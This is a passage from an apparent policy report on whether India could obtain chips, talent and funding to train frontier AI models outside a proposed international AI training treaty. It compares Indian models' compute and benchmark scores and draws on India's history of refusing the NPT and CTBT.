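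Software would fail more slowly. Nvidia would stop sending updates and engineers, but the versions already installed should keep working, and an operator could disconnect the cluster from the internet to reduce the risk from unpatched security flaws. New techniques would be harder to adopt, because developers elsewhere would write their software for newer chips. Indian engineers would have to adapt it for the old ones, much as DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level chip code. Nvidia describes its Fleet Intelligence software as a way to verify chips, not to switch them off. An operator could probably stop using it after a cut-off, because the operator would have no more deliveries to lose.

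American law would also continue to apply to chips already in India. Under the November rule, the owner of chips already installed abroad needs new authorisation if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The US could set a similar condition for training runs that the agreement bans. It could not enforce this condition inside India without India's help, but it could punish an owner that depends on American partners, as Reliance does.

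India could add to its stock of chips if it expected a cut-off. A treaty would probably take months or years to negotiate, and 100,000 more H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price. But Indian buyers would be competing with others stockpiling for the same reason, and the United States could cap exports during the talks, using the Diffusion Rule as a model. Buying early would also cost India money if no agreement followed, because the chips would lose value as newer ones appeared.

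### Chinese chips, smuggling and foreign cloud

China is the only country with a large AI chip industry outside the American supply chain, but its companies have few chips to spare. Bhandari writes that a shortage of chips and chipmaking equipment has forced them to serve customers at home and give up markets such as India. Chinese developers also want American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Business Standard quotes.

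India has also been reluctant to rely on Chinese technology for sensitive systems, as its treatment of Huawei in telecoms shows. A cut-off might make it less cautious. China would also have to be willing to sell, but Scher and colleagues expect it to lead an agreement alongside the United States. Chinese chips would help India most under a Western agreement that China had refused to join, though India would then depend on its main Asian rival instead of America.

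Smuggling works better for small training runs than large ones. The 320 H100s needed for a run at the MIRI draft's limit fit in 40 ordinary servers of eight GPUs each. The 160,000 needed for a run the size of Grok 4's would fill 20,000 servers, and it would be hard to hide the purchase of that many servers from the few companies that make them.

China's experience suggests that companies can get around export controls even at large scale. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). He gave his evidence in a social media post, and some of the companies may have rented the chips abroad. Fedasiuk says the White House traced the training of Moonshot's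 Kimi K3 to servers in Thailand. Chinese companies have had years to build networks of intermediaries, though, and Indian buyers have never needed them.

Renting computing power abroad would be easier than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh. An Indian developer could also rent computing power in a third country. But a cloud company in a member state would have to obey the agreement, and one in a non-member state would soon face the same embargo as India, so the developer would be renting from that country's ageing stock of chips.

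The November rule would be a poor model for stopping such rentals because it was written for larger customers. An Indian developer could stay below the rule's threshold and still finish a run above 10^24 FLOP. Members would need a limit closer to the MIRI draft's cluster threshold of 16 H100s, and they would have to check far more customers.

### With and without the United States

The United States could impose most of an embargo by itself. It could require licences for chip exports to India, refuse to grant them, and threaten sanctions against companies that helped India get round the controls. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined, India would also be unable to buy the machines, memory or materials for its own fabs. Exporters of nuclear technology similarly tightened their controls after India's 1974 test. The United States has imposed export controls on China for more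 than four years without stopping Chinese developers, but China has its own chip industry and India does not.

Without the United States, the other supplier countries would struggle to withhold chips from India. Taiwan could stop TSMC from making chips for India, but most Indian buyers order from Nvidia, an American company. To cut off those buyers, Taiwan would have to make Nvidia promise not to resell to India, or stop supplying Nvidia. Either would mean confronting the United States, on which Taiwan depends most for its defence. The Netherlands and South Korea would face a milder version of the same problem. An agreement among these countries that the United States opposed would therefore do little to reduce India's supply of finished GPUs, though it could delay India's fabs.

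In early 2026 the United States opposed such agreements. Raja Mohan describes the Trump administration as rejecting treaty-based approaches to governing AI, and the joint statement with India shows the same preference. While that position lasts, India can buy chips whether or not it signs an agreement, and its main limits are money and construction time. A change in US policy would affect India's supply more than a treaty signed by every other country. India could also lose access without a treaty, since the Diffusion Rule would have restricted it for reasons unrelated to limits on AI training.

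## Does India have the people, the money and the experience to build a frontier model?

Indian start-ups have trained several mid-sized models since early 2026, but nothing close to the frontier. The largest Indian training run whose size is public produced Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model and took about 7×10^23 FLOP. That is three-quarters of the MIRI draft's limit and less than a six-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. The government or a conglomerate such as Reliance could fund a much larger run. It would be harder to find people in India who have managed one, because most of the country's leading AI researchers work abroad.

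### Many engineers, few AI researchers

India's colleges had nearly 4 million engineering undergraduates in 2021-22, according to the Ministry of Education's survey of higher education, which implies somewhat fewer than a million graduates a year in all branches, from civil engineering to computing. Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, counted about 1.9 million people in the 1,700 or so centres that foreign companies ran in India in the year to March 2024, doing work that ranged from chip design to accounting. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had about 22 million Indian accounts in 2025, many of them probably students'. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that India is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub and that a Stanford University index of AI activity ranked it third in the world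 in November 2025.

These figures show that an Indian AI company could easily hire people to collect data, write software and build products, but they provide little evidence of how many people could design a frontier model or keep its training stable.

The American think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 5 per cent of the top fifth of researchers had earned their first degree in India, and about one in five of the Indian-trained researchers still worked there. That would put about 1 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers in India. If India has the same share of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who Scher and colleagues think can advance frontier AI, it has between a few dozen and a few hundred of them. This is a rough guess, since the data are four years old and miss engineers who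 do not publish.

The teams behind India's models are small. Soket AI has about 20 people, according to CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Gnani.ai, which the IndiaAI Mission also supports, built its latest model with a core team of six people and a technical lead. Chariot AI's founders are two young researchers who came back to India to build models, according to CIOL's *Chariot Builds 11B AI Model Under IndiaAI Mission, Focuses on Speech*. They claim that training three sizes of a model in a single run is 62 per cent faster than training each separately, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

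So emigrants can return. If India had not signed, the MIRI draft's limits on AI research in member states might speed this up, because Indian researchers in California would have an obvious place to go. A few dozen experienced people could transform teams of this size, but their return would depend on whether anyone in India could offer them enough chips.

Much of what they would bring is experience of things going wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes one example at Gnani. The team had added 32,000 new word fragments to an existing model and wanted to train only those, keeping everything else frozen. But the training software also applied weight decay, a routine correction that slowly shrinks parameters even when they are not being trained. Over 8,000 steps it shifted the frozen fragments by about 4 per cent. The model's score on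 a test of everyday reasoning fell from 79 per cent before any changes to 34 per cent, not far above guessing. The engineers fixed the fault by restoring the frozen values after every step.

A mistake like that costs little on a small model. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take 160,000 H100s, and a fault that went unnoticed for a week on that many chips would waste about $40 million at the Mission's rental prices. No Indian team is known to have trained on more than a few thousand chips.

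### The models Indian developers have trained

Of the 12 organisations the Mission has chosen to build models, Sarvam has got furthest. It announced models of 30 and 105 billion parameters at the Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on the Mission's GPUs. It used 16 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. Sarvam generated a lot of synthetic text for them and devoted a substantial share of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

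A few months earlier, Sarvam had been planning a 120-billion-parameter model trained on more than 17 trillion tokens, 17 to 20 per cent of them Indian data, according to *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February* (Das, 2025). The finished model was a little smaller but arrived on time. Sarvam had adapted its previous model from one by the French company Mistral, so this was a real step up in skill.

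BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has built Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model covering 22 Indian languages, according to *India's Sovereign AI Surge*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. In September 2025 the government gave BharatGen ₹988.6 crore (about $106 million) to build a trillion-parameter model, according to The Hans India's *India Selects 8 Organisations, Including IIT Bombay, to Build Trillion-Parameter AI Model*.

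Three more models followed on 3 November 2026. Soket trained EKA-1, which has 26.3 billion parameters, on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026). Soket designed it for mathematics, coding and banking. ZenteiQ, a company led by the academic Sashikumar Ganesan, released Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, which are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection.

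ZenteiQ trained its models on Google's AI chips. Ganesan said it would otherwise have had to wait another three to four months for GPUs, according to Sharma's *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*. The wait is odd because many of the Mission's GPUs were idle, but many of those were probably not installed or were the wrong kind for training.

### How large the runs were

EKA-1 would have passed the MIRI draft's limit, at 1.2×10^24 FLOP, if it used all its parameters for every token, but it almost certainly uses far fewer. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* describes it as a "sparse hybrid" model, and sparse models activate only some of their parameters for each token. CFi.CN puts the active number at about 3 billion, which lowers the estimate:

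6 × 3 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.4×10^23 FLOP

Only one source says that EKA-1 has 3 billion active parameters, but the figure is plausible. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a sparse hybrid model of similar size, activates about 3.3 billion of its 32 billion parameters. With 3 billion, EKA-1 used about a seventh of the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows. It would need 22 billion active parameters to reach that limit, and a model with that many would hardly be called sparse.

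Sarvam's models also use a sparse design called mixture-of-experts, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. The larger one has 10.3 billion active parameters, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, and the smaller has 2.4 billion. There is less published information about the other models. Param2's active parameter count comes from its full name, which appears in the references of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model.

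| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4×10^23 FLOP |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3×10^23 FLOP |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 billion | about 3 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.4×10^23 FLOP |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | Unknown | Probably below 5×10^23 FLOP |
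| Chariot-1 | 11 billion | 4 billion | Unknown | Probably below 8×10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |

The upper limits for Param2 and Chariot-1 assume that neither was trained on more text than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the same assumption, training Dhīr 5B would also have taken less than 10^24 FLOP, even if all 5 billion of its parameters were active.

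No Indian model is therefore known to have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit. Sarvam 105B came closest, and would have exceeded it if later training, such as reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), added about a third more compute. Under the draft, Sarvam would have needed permission from American and Chinese inspectors for both of its models.

The next generation of Indian models could pass the limit easily. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Mint that the company expects to release a 120-billion-parameter model in the first quarter of 2027. If a tenth of its parameters are active, as in Sarvam 105B, training would take 8.6×10^23 FLOP on 12 trillion tokens or 2.4×10^24 on 33 trillion. A trillion-parameter model with DeepSeek's proportion of active parameters would take between 2×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP on the same amounts of text. Even the upper figure is only about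 an eightieth of Grok 4's training compute. Upperwal told Mint that Soket had no date for a trillion-parameter model, although CFi.CN reports that it will attempt one in the second half of 2027.

The final runs also used little of the computing time that these companies received. Pre-training both Sarvam models would have taken 4,096 H100s about a week at 40 per cent utilisation, while Sarvam's project budget would pay for about six months on the same chips. EKA-1's pre-training would have cost about $140,000 at ₹140 per GPU-hour, while Upperwal puts the core research and development at $7-8 million. The chips probably ran well below 40 per cent utilisation some of the time, but most of the difference must have gone on experiments, synthetic data, later training and salaries. A company has to pay for some of this before it can start its final run.

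### How good the models are

Sarvam reports that its larger model, Sarvam 105B, performs roughly as well as three open models of similar size. In its post, it reports a score of 78.7 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and higher scores on some mathematics tests. The post also gives Sarvam 30B two different scores, 80.0 and 88.3, on one mathematics contest, so its figures need checking.

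Independent test results were much less favorable. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model a score of 18 and the smaller one 12 in early April.

| Size class | Sarvam | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 billion parameters | 18 | gpt-oss-120B 33, Mistral Small 4 27, GLM-4.5-Air 23, INTELLECT-3 22 |
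| About 30 billion parameters | 12 | GLM-4.7-Flash 30, Nemotron Cascade 2 28, Qwen3 30B 22, Qwen3 32B 17 |

Sarvam was well behind older models of the same size, such as gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This is partly because Sarvam's models activate fewer parameters. They were especially weak at practical computer work. On a hard test of command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 per cent and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. Both Sarvam models also tended to give wrong answers when they should have declined to answer. Sarvam 105B did beat GLM-4.5-Air on some tests of tool use.

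The gap with the best models of any size is even larger. In late September 2026, on a later version of the same index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Xiaomi claimed 46 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but Sarvam 105B would have to more than double its score to match the best open model and triple it to match the best closed one. Soket published EKA-1's parameters only on 1 December, so outsiders had barely begun to test it.

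Indian developers do better in Indian languages. In Sarvam's own comparison, its larger model won 90 per cent of contests against other models across 22 languages. Sarvam wrote the questions in English and had them translated, then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 to judge the contests. A company's own test of its model is weak evidence, but the result is believable because foreign developers had given these languages little attention. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan said in a November 2025 panel discussion that less than 1 per cent of the data in existing models was Indian, Das reported.

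### What the money would buy

The Mission's budget for foundation models is ₹1,971.37 crore, or about $212 million. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The technology services company HCLTech provided $150 million of that, according to New Kerala's *Sarvam Raises $234M Series B at $1.5B Valuation* (2026).

The table shows how much training compute each sum would buy if all of it were spent on renting H100s at ₹140 per GPU-hour, with 40 per cent utilisation. That price is low by world standards, and no Indian provider has enough H100s to supply the larger amounts of compute.

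| Money | Amount | Compute it could rent |
|---|---|---|
| Core research and development for EKA-1 | $7-8 million | 7×10^24 FLOP |
| Government grant to BharatGen | $106 million | 1×10^26 FLOP |
| Mission's foundation-model budget | $212 million | 2×10^26 FLOP |
| Sarvam's first close, June 2026 | $234 million | 2.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Rent for a run the size of Grok 4's | $520 million | 5×10^26 FLOP |
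| Rent for the estimated largest run of mid-2026 | $2.6 billion | 2.5×10^27 FLOP |

The Mission's foundation-model budget and Sarvam's new funding total $446 million, which would not cover one run the size of Grok 4's even if all of it went to renting chips. The BharatGen grant is larger relative to its task. The final training run for a trillion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens would need about $6 million of computing time, leaving most of the grant for experiments, data and staff.

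Frontier developers also spend much more on research than on the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and models it never released. The $5 billion is 24 times the Mission's five-year foundation-model budget. Another Epoch AI study estimated that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models. Indian engineers cost less than American ones, but the few people with frontier experience can get American pay anywhere.

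Private investors in India have been slow to accept costs on this scale. Soket spent two years looking for venture capital, but most investors preferred companies that build applications, according to CFi.CN. The government then provided $21 million of Soket's $27 million first round. Soket still has no paying customers. The consultant Kashyap Kompella told Mint that Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 with ten employees. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round*, calls Sarvam's funding "a drop in the ocean" by frontier standards. It would pay for less than six days of Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites.

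Attitudes may be changing, though. Upperwal says Soket is discussing a second funding round of $250-300 million. That is more than the Mission has budgeted for all 12 of its developers.

### Could a conglomerate or the government pay?

Reliance could afford to train a frontier model. Renting the computing time for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about 5 per cent of its $10.1 billion yearly profit, and research on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024 would cost half of that profit. Reliance could also avoid much of the chip cost by using its first fleet of chips at Jamnagar, if it was willing to stop using them for its own services.

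Reliance could not pay for frontier training runs for long if they kept growing. Renting the computing for a run as large as the largest in mid-2026 would cost $2.6 billion. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and the price of computing falls by a third, a frontier run a year later would cost nearly $9 billion. That is almost all of Reliance's annual profit, before any spending on research. If an agreement stopped that growth, the cost of a frontier run would fall every year instead, and Reliance could take its time.

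Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of a reason to spend it. Reliance already offers its customers Google's Gemini and sells services based on Meta's Llama. Its own model would have to be better than both to earn back billions of dollars, and competitors would still be giving away strong open models. The clearest example of an Indian company paying for model development is HCLTech's investment in Sarvam, which is a twentieth of the cost of a training run at the 2026 frontier. HCLTech serves large companies and government agencies, so it can profit from an adequate model that runs on the customer's own computers.

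The government has fewer commercial worries. In July 2026 it approved ₹1.27 lakh crore for semiconductors, 64 times what the Mission set aside for foundation models. A similar commitment to AI would pay for several training runs the size of Grok 4's and the research behind them. But Das quotes Abhishek Singh, the official responsible for the Mission, as saying in November 2025 that India needed thousands of GPUs to get near the best in the world "and for that we need more investment from the industry".

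### Could open models and automated research make up for missing people?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already save Indian teams much work. Gnani, which originally planned to build a voice model of 14 billion parameters, started its new text model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Raj and colleagues call the text model sovereign. Seven people could build the text model because Nvidia had already done the hardest part. They expanded the vocabulary so that the model splits Indian words into 39 per cent fewer pieces, then trained it further on Indian text.

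The released model gained 5.2 points on a set of Indian-language tests and lost 1.7 on English ones. The team then found a problem when it used reinforcement learning to improve the model's mathematics. Asked about Indian-language texts, the model answered in English 92 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, because the rewards did not depend on the language of the answer. A separate experiment with better rewards fixed this. Adapting a foreign model in this way makes it more useful in India but gives it no lead over the original.

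Nvidia has also made the data problem easier. Its paper *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a collection, which other developers can use, of about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages. Nvidia produced it by translating English documents with Google's Gemma 4 model. Training Gnani's model on all of it would take about 6×10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 at which the MIRI draft would ban further training of an existing model. An Indian company could therefore adapt a foreign model to Indian languages and stay within the treaty's limits.

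A company outside the agreement could go further and start from a much stronger open model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An Indian team that continued training it would benefit from years of DeepSeek's experience, including design choices the team might not have thought of. The team would still need people who can run a model of 1.6 trillion parameters across thousands of chips, but it would need fewer of them and could make more mistakes and still succeed. Even if an agreement stopped developers in member states from training better models, the copies already in India would remain just as useful.

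AI can also replace some of the people. Indian teams already use models for work that once took many annotators, such as writing reference answers and judging quality, and Soket is using EKA-1 to help train a larger model. Leading American developers hand a growing share of their programming and research to their own AI systems. If those systems became good enough to find a fault like the one at Gnani before it ruined a run, India's shortage of experienced staff would matter much less.

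The best of these systems are American, however, and India lost access to some American models in June 2026. An embargo would probably cut off the rest, leaving Indian developers with open models that they run themselves. Automated researchers also need chips to run and to carry out the experiments they propose. A country with a few hundred frontier researchers and a million H100s would gain enormously from automated researchers. India has perhaps a few hundred such human researchers but, even on a generous count, only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in Indian hands, so its researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

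## Why did India refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and does that predict refusal of an AI agreement?

India refused the NPT in 1968 mainly because China, which had defeated it in a border war six years earlier, had nuclear weapons and no other power would promise to defend India against them. In public, Indian diplomats objected that the treaty let five states keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire any. Judging by this history, India would probably refuse an AI agreement that left China free to train larger models. The history is weaker evidence about how India would respond to an agreement that also bound China, and it does not show that India would train frontier models after refusing to sign.

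### Two classes of state

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had held its first test in October 1964.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the two groups different duties. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to other states or help them make any. The others promise not to make or acquire them, and must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them help with civilian nuclear power and commits all members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. It sets no date for the five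 to disarm and does not oblige them to accept inspections.

Because the treaty's cut-off date is fixed, India can't join as a nuclear-weapon state. It could join only by giving up its weapons, and Indian diplomats have told the UN that there is "no question" of that, according to domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet*.

India had wanted a different treaty. The Indian government's *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper that ministers laid before parliament after the 1998 tests, says that in 1965 India and a few other non-aligned states proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals while everyone else promised not to build any. India's ambassador V. C. Trivedi gave the fullest version of its case to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in September 1967, in a speech printed in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record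 of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*.

Trivedi argued that nuclear weapons had spread because the existing powers kept making them, so a treaty had to stop every country from making them. He saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He also wanted the drafters to remove the ban on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. He was more flexible on inspections. He thought checking the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium was enough, but India would accept wider controls if they applied equally to the nuclear powers. He knew those powers would not agree to a timetable for disarming, so he asked for a separate article in which they solemnly resolved to disarm.

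The final treaty included an article on disarmament, though a weak one, and India still refused to sign, which suggests that the wording was not the only problem.

### What Indian officials wrote in private

In two confidential papers from April 1968, which historians have since published, Indian officials distinguished their public arguments from their reasons for refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a note to the government, the ambassador Azim Husain (1968) listed four public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no useful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without weapons.

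He then admitted that the first objection was "purely tactical" and did not carry much conviction, because the treaty was only ever meant to stop weapons spreading to new states. He also called India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions scientifically untenable. He advised that if other states improved the text, India should welcome the changes and say they did not go far enough. Nine days later, P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's chief adviser, ordered the UN delegation to do this. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) added that it was "safe to predict" that no proposal would go far enough.

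Haksar pointed out that China was hostile to India and would remain outside the treaty. Husain warned diplomats against overemphasizing the Chinese threat in public. If the threat looked like India's real reason for refusing the treaty, the nuclear powers could respond by offering stronger guarantees. Talk of the threat would also strengthen Indians who wanted a bomb. Haksar told the delegation not to mention Pakistan at all.

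India asked the major powers for protection before it refused to sign. According to the 1998 paper, India decided that it could not sign when, and because, they "felt unable" to give the assurances. The government wrote that paper to justify its tests, but Husain's note supports part of the account. The guarantee on offer in 1968 covered only states that signed, and any action depended on the Security Council, where one veto could stop it. By then, though, Husain was writing as if India might no longer want guarantees. *NPT@50*, published by IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, concludes from his note that the government had decided to refuse well before the joint American-Soviet draft. But his phrase about the decision continuing "to remain firm" proves only that it was made before April 1968.

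The officials also wanted to keep the ability to build a bomb. Haksar wrote that refusal was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open", which suggests that keeping them open was part of the reason. IDSA adds that many Indians had been calling for a bomb since China's first test, so signing would have hurt the government politically at home.

The UN vote on the treaty in June 1968 helps to separate these motives. The IAEA's list of the votes shows four states against it and 21 abstaining, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. All 25 except India have since joined the NPT. Brazil had shared India's objections to unequal rules and to the ban on peaceful explosions, but it had no hostile nuclear power on its border, and it joined in 1998, the year India tested nuclear weapons. Many governments that disliked the treaty's inequality still joined, so India's security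 is the most plausible reason it did not.

Pakistan gave India a second reason to stay out of the treaty. Pakistan began a weapons programme after losing the 1971 war to India, and with Chinese help it could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s. By 1996 Indian officials were citing neighbours' "clandestine" weapons programmes as well as open ones.

### The price of staying out

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi warned parliament in April 1968 that India might lose foreign aid if it refused to sign. India lost more after it exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful, on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and in 1975 seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to coordinate their controls, forming what became the Nuclear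 Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear sites, which India would not do.

In 1978 the United States passed a law that stopped nuclear exports to states without full inspections, even though it had promised fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. According to Frontline's *From nuclear adventurism to appeasement*, in 1981 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan still defended India's right to that fuel under the original agreement. France eventually supplied the fuel. Meanwhile, India built its own versions of the Canadian power reactor, which were small and often short of uranium.

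India next refused the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which forbids all states alike to explode a nuclear device. The nuclear powers had already conducted about 2,000 tests, and India had conducted one. Using data from their tests, the United States and others could maintain and improve their weapons through computer simulation and experiments that fall short of a nuclear explosion. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said the treaty reflected the "technological preferences" of the nuclear powers, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). The 1998 paper stated India's own interest more directly, saying that signing would have held India's nuclear potential at "an unacceptably low level".

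India at first planned to stay out of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without blocking it. It announced that it would not sign and withdrew its monitoring stations from the treaty's planned network. Then, on 28 June 1996, the negotiators added a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. The foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, told parliament that this forced India to oppose the text itself (*Statement re Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India's objection blocked the text there. Ghose complained that the clause denied India its "right of voluntary consent", according to a United Nations (1996) summary of her August speech.

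The American ambassador called India insincere and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). He was largely right about the option, but the clause requiring India to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it could take effect still made matters worse. The treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. It has still not taken effect, because India and several other states that must ratify it have not done so. If negotiators try to force India into an AI agreement by making its signature a condition for the agreement to take effect, the agreement could stall in the same way.

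India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed two weeks later. The Glenn Amendment, an American law, then required President Clinton to stop aid, military sales and government credit, and gave him no power to waive the penalties. Morrow and Carriere (1999) found in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* that India lost only $51.3 million of American aid, but Japan cancelled $1.2 billion of loans and the large industrial countries opposed new World Bank lending except for basic needs.

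Private investors reacted more strongly than governments did. Between April and June 1998, India's net capital inflow was $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a fall equal to about 1 per cent of its national income. The Asian financial crisis, which had already frightened investors, may have caused some of that fall. India replaced the money by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad, and by October its foreign reserves were higher than before the tests. Rediff's *Sanctions Have Little Impact On India, Pak* (1999) cites a far lower estimate from the US International Trade Commission, which put the cost to India at as little as $320 million because Japanese, European and Asian suppliers had replaced American ones.

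Within six months the United States had lifted nearly all the penalties. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes members of Congress renouncing sanctions they had just supported, partly under pressure from American business. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), no other country copied the American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, so India could buy such goods elsewhere.

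### How India regained access

After the 1998 tests, India offered several things the treaties demanded, but as its own decisions. It announced a voluntary moratorium on testing, offered to negotiate a ban on making new material for bombs, and stressed that it had always controlled its nuclear exports. India gave up little by stopping tests then because, according to the 1998 paper, they had already given its scientists the data they needed to design weapons of several sizes and simulate new ones. India still calls its moratorium voluntary and still refuses the CTBT, according to a Scroll.in report on a speech by a foreign secretary.

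In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian sites from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and bring its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2006 it classified as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors it had running or under construction. The other eight, and everything that made material for weapons, stayed closed to inspectors.

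The NSG could make an exception to its rules only by unanimous agreement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out, and China was reluctant, but on 6 September 2008 the members approved a waiver under heavy American pressure. They could now sell India fuel and reactors although it had neither signed the NPT nor opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India's power reactors had been running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel, and imported uranium helped raise that to close to 80 per cent within four years.

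India did not regain everything. China has blocked its application to become a full NSG member since 2016, and American law would end the cooperation if India tested again. India had waited 34 years after its 1974 test for the waiver, and got it largely because the United States hoped India would help to balance China. Few other states could have offered that. India also benefits from the NPT without signing it, because the treaty limits how many other states have bombs, as Alvira (2026) argues in *Memo from New York*. Alvira warns that the treaty is under growing strain, since its members had just failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

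### The treaties India joined

India has given up weapons under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all its members, including the United States and Russia, to make or keep chemical weapons, and it subjects them all to inspection. India signed it within days of its opening for signature in 1993. In 1988 India had not publicly admitted to having such weapons, and in a 1992 declaration with Pakistan it promised never to make them. In 1997 it declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, and by 2009 it had destroyed all of it, eight years before Russia and fourteen before the United States.

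The 1998 paper cites this convention as proof that India accepts arms control when the rules are "universal and non-discriminatory". Those rules only partly explain why India joined. India's nuclear capability already deterred attack, so its mustard agent had little military value. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which would have hurt India's large chemical industry if India had stayed out.

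India's decision to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, depended on money. India used very little of these chemicals and argued that the rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, should pay poorer ones to replace them. In London in 1990, the members created a fund of $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if India and China joined. India joined in 1992. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. India had no objection to these unequal rules, because they worked in its favour.

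The NPT was a different kind of bargain from an AI agreement. Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in 1967 that India's position had "nothing to do with compensation". No payment in 1968 could have persuaded India to accept a nuclear-armed China next door, though a security guarantee it believed might have.

| Treaty | Are the rules the same for all? | What joining would cost India | India's decision |
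|---|---|---|---|
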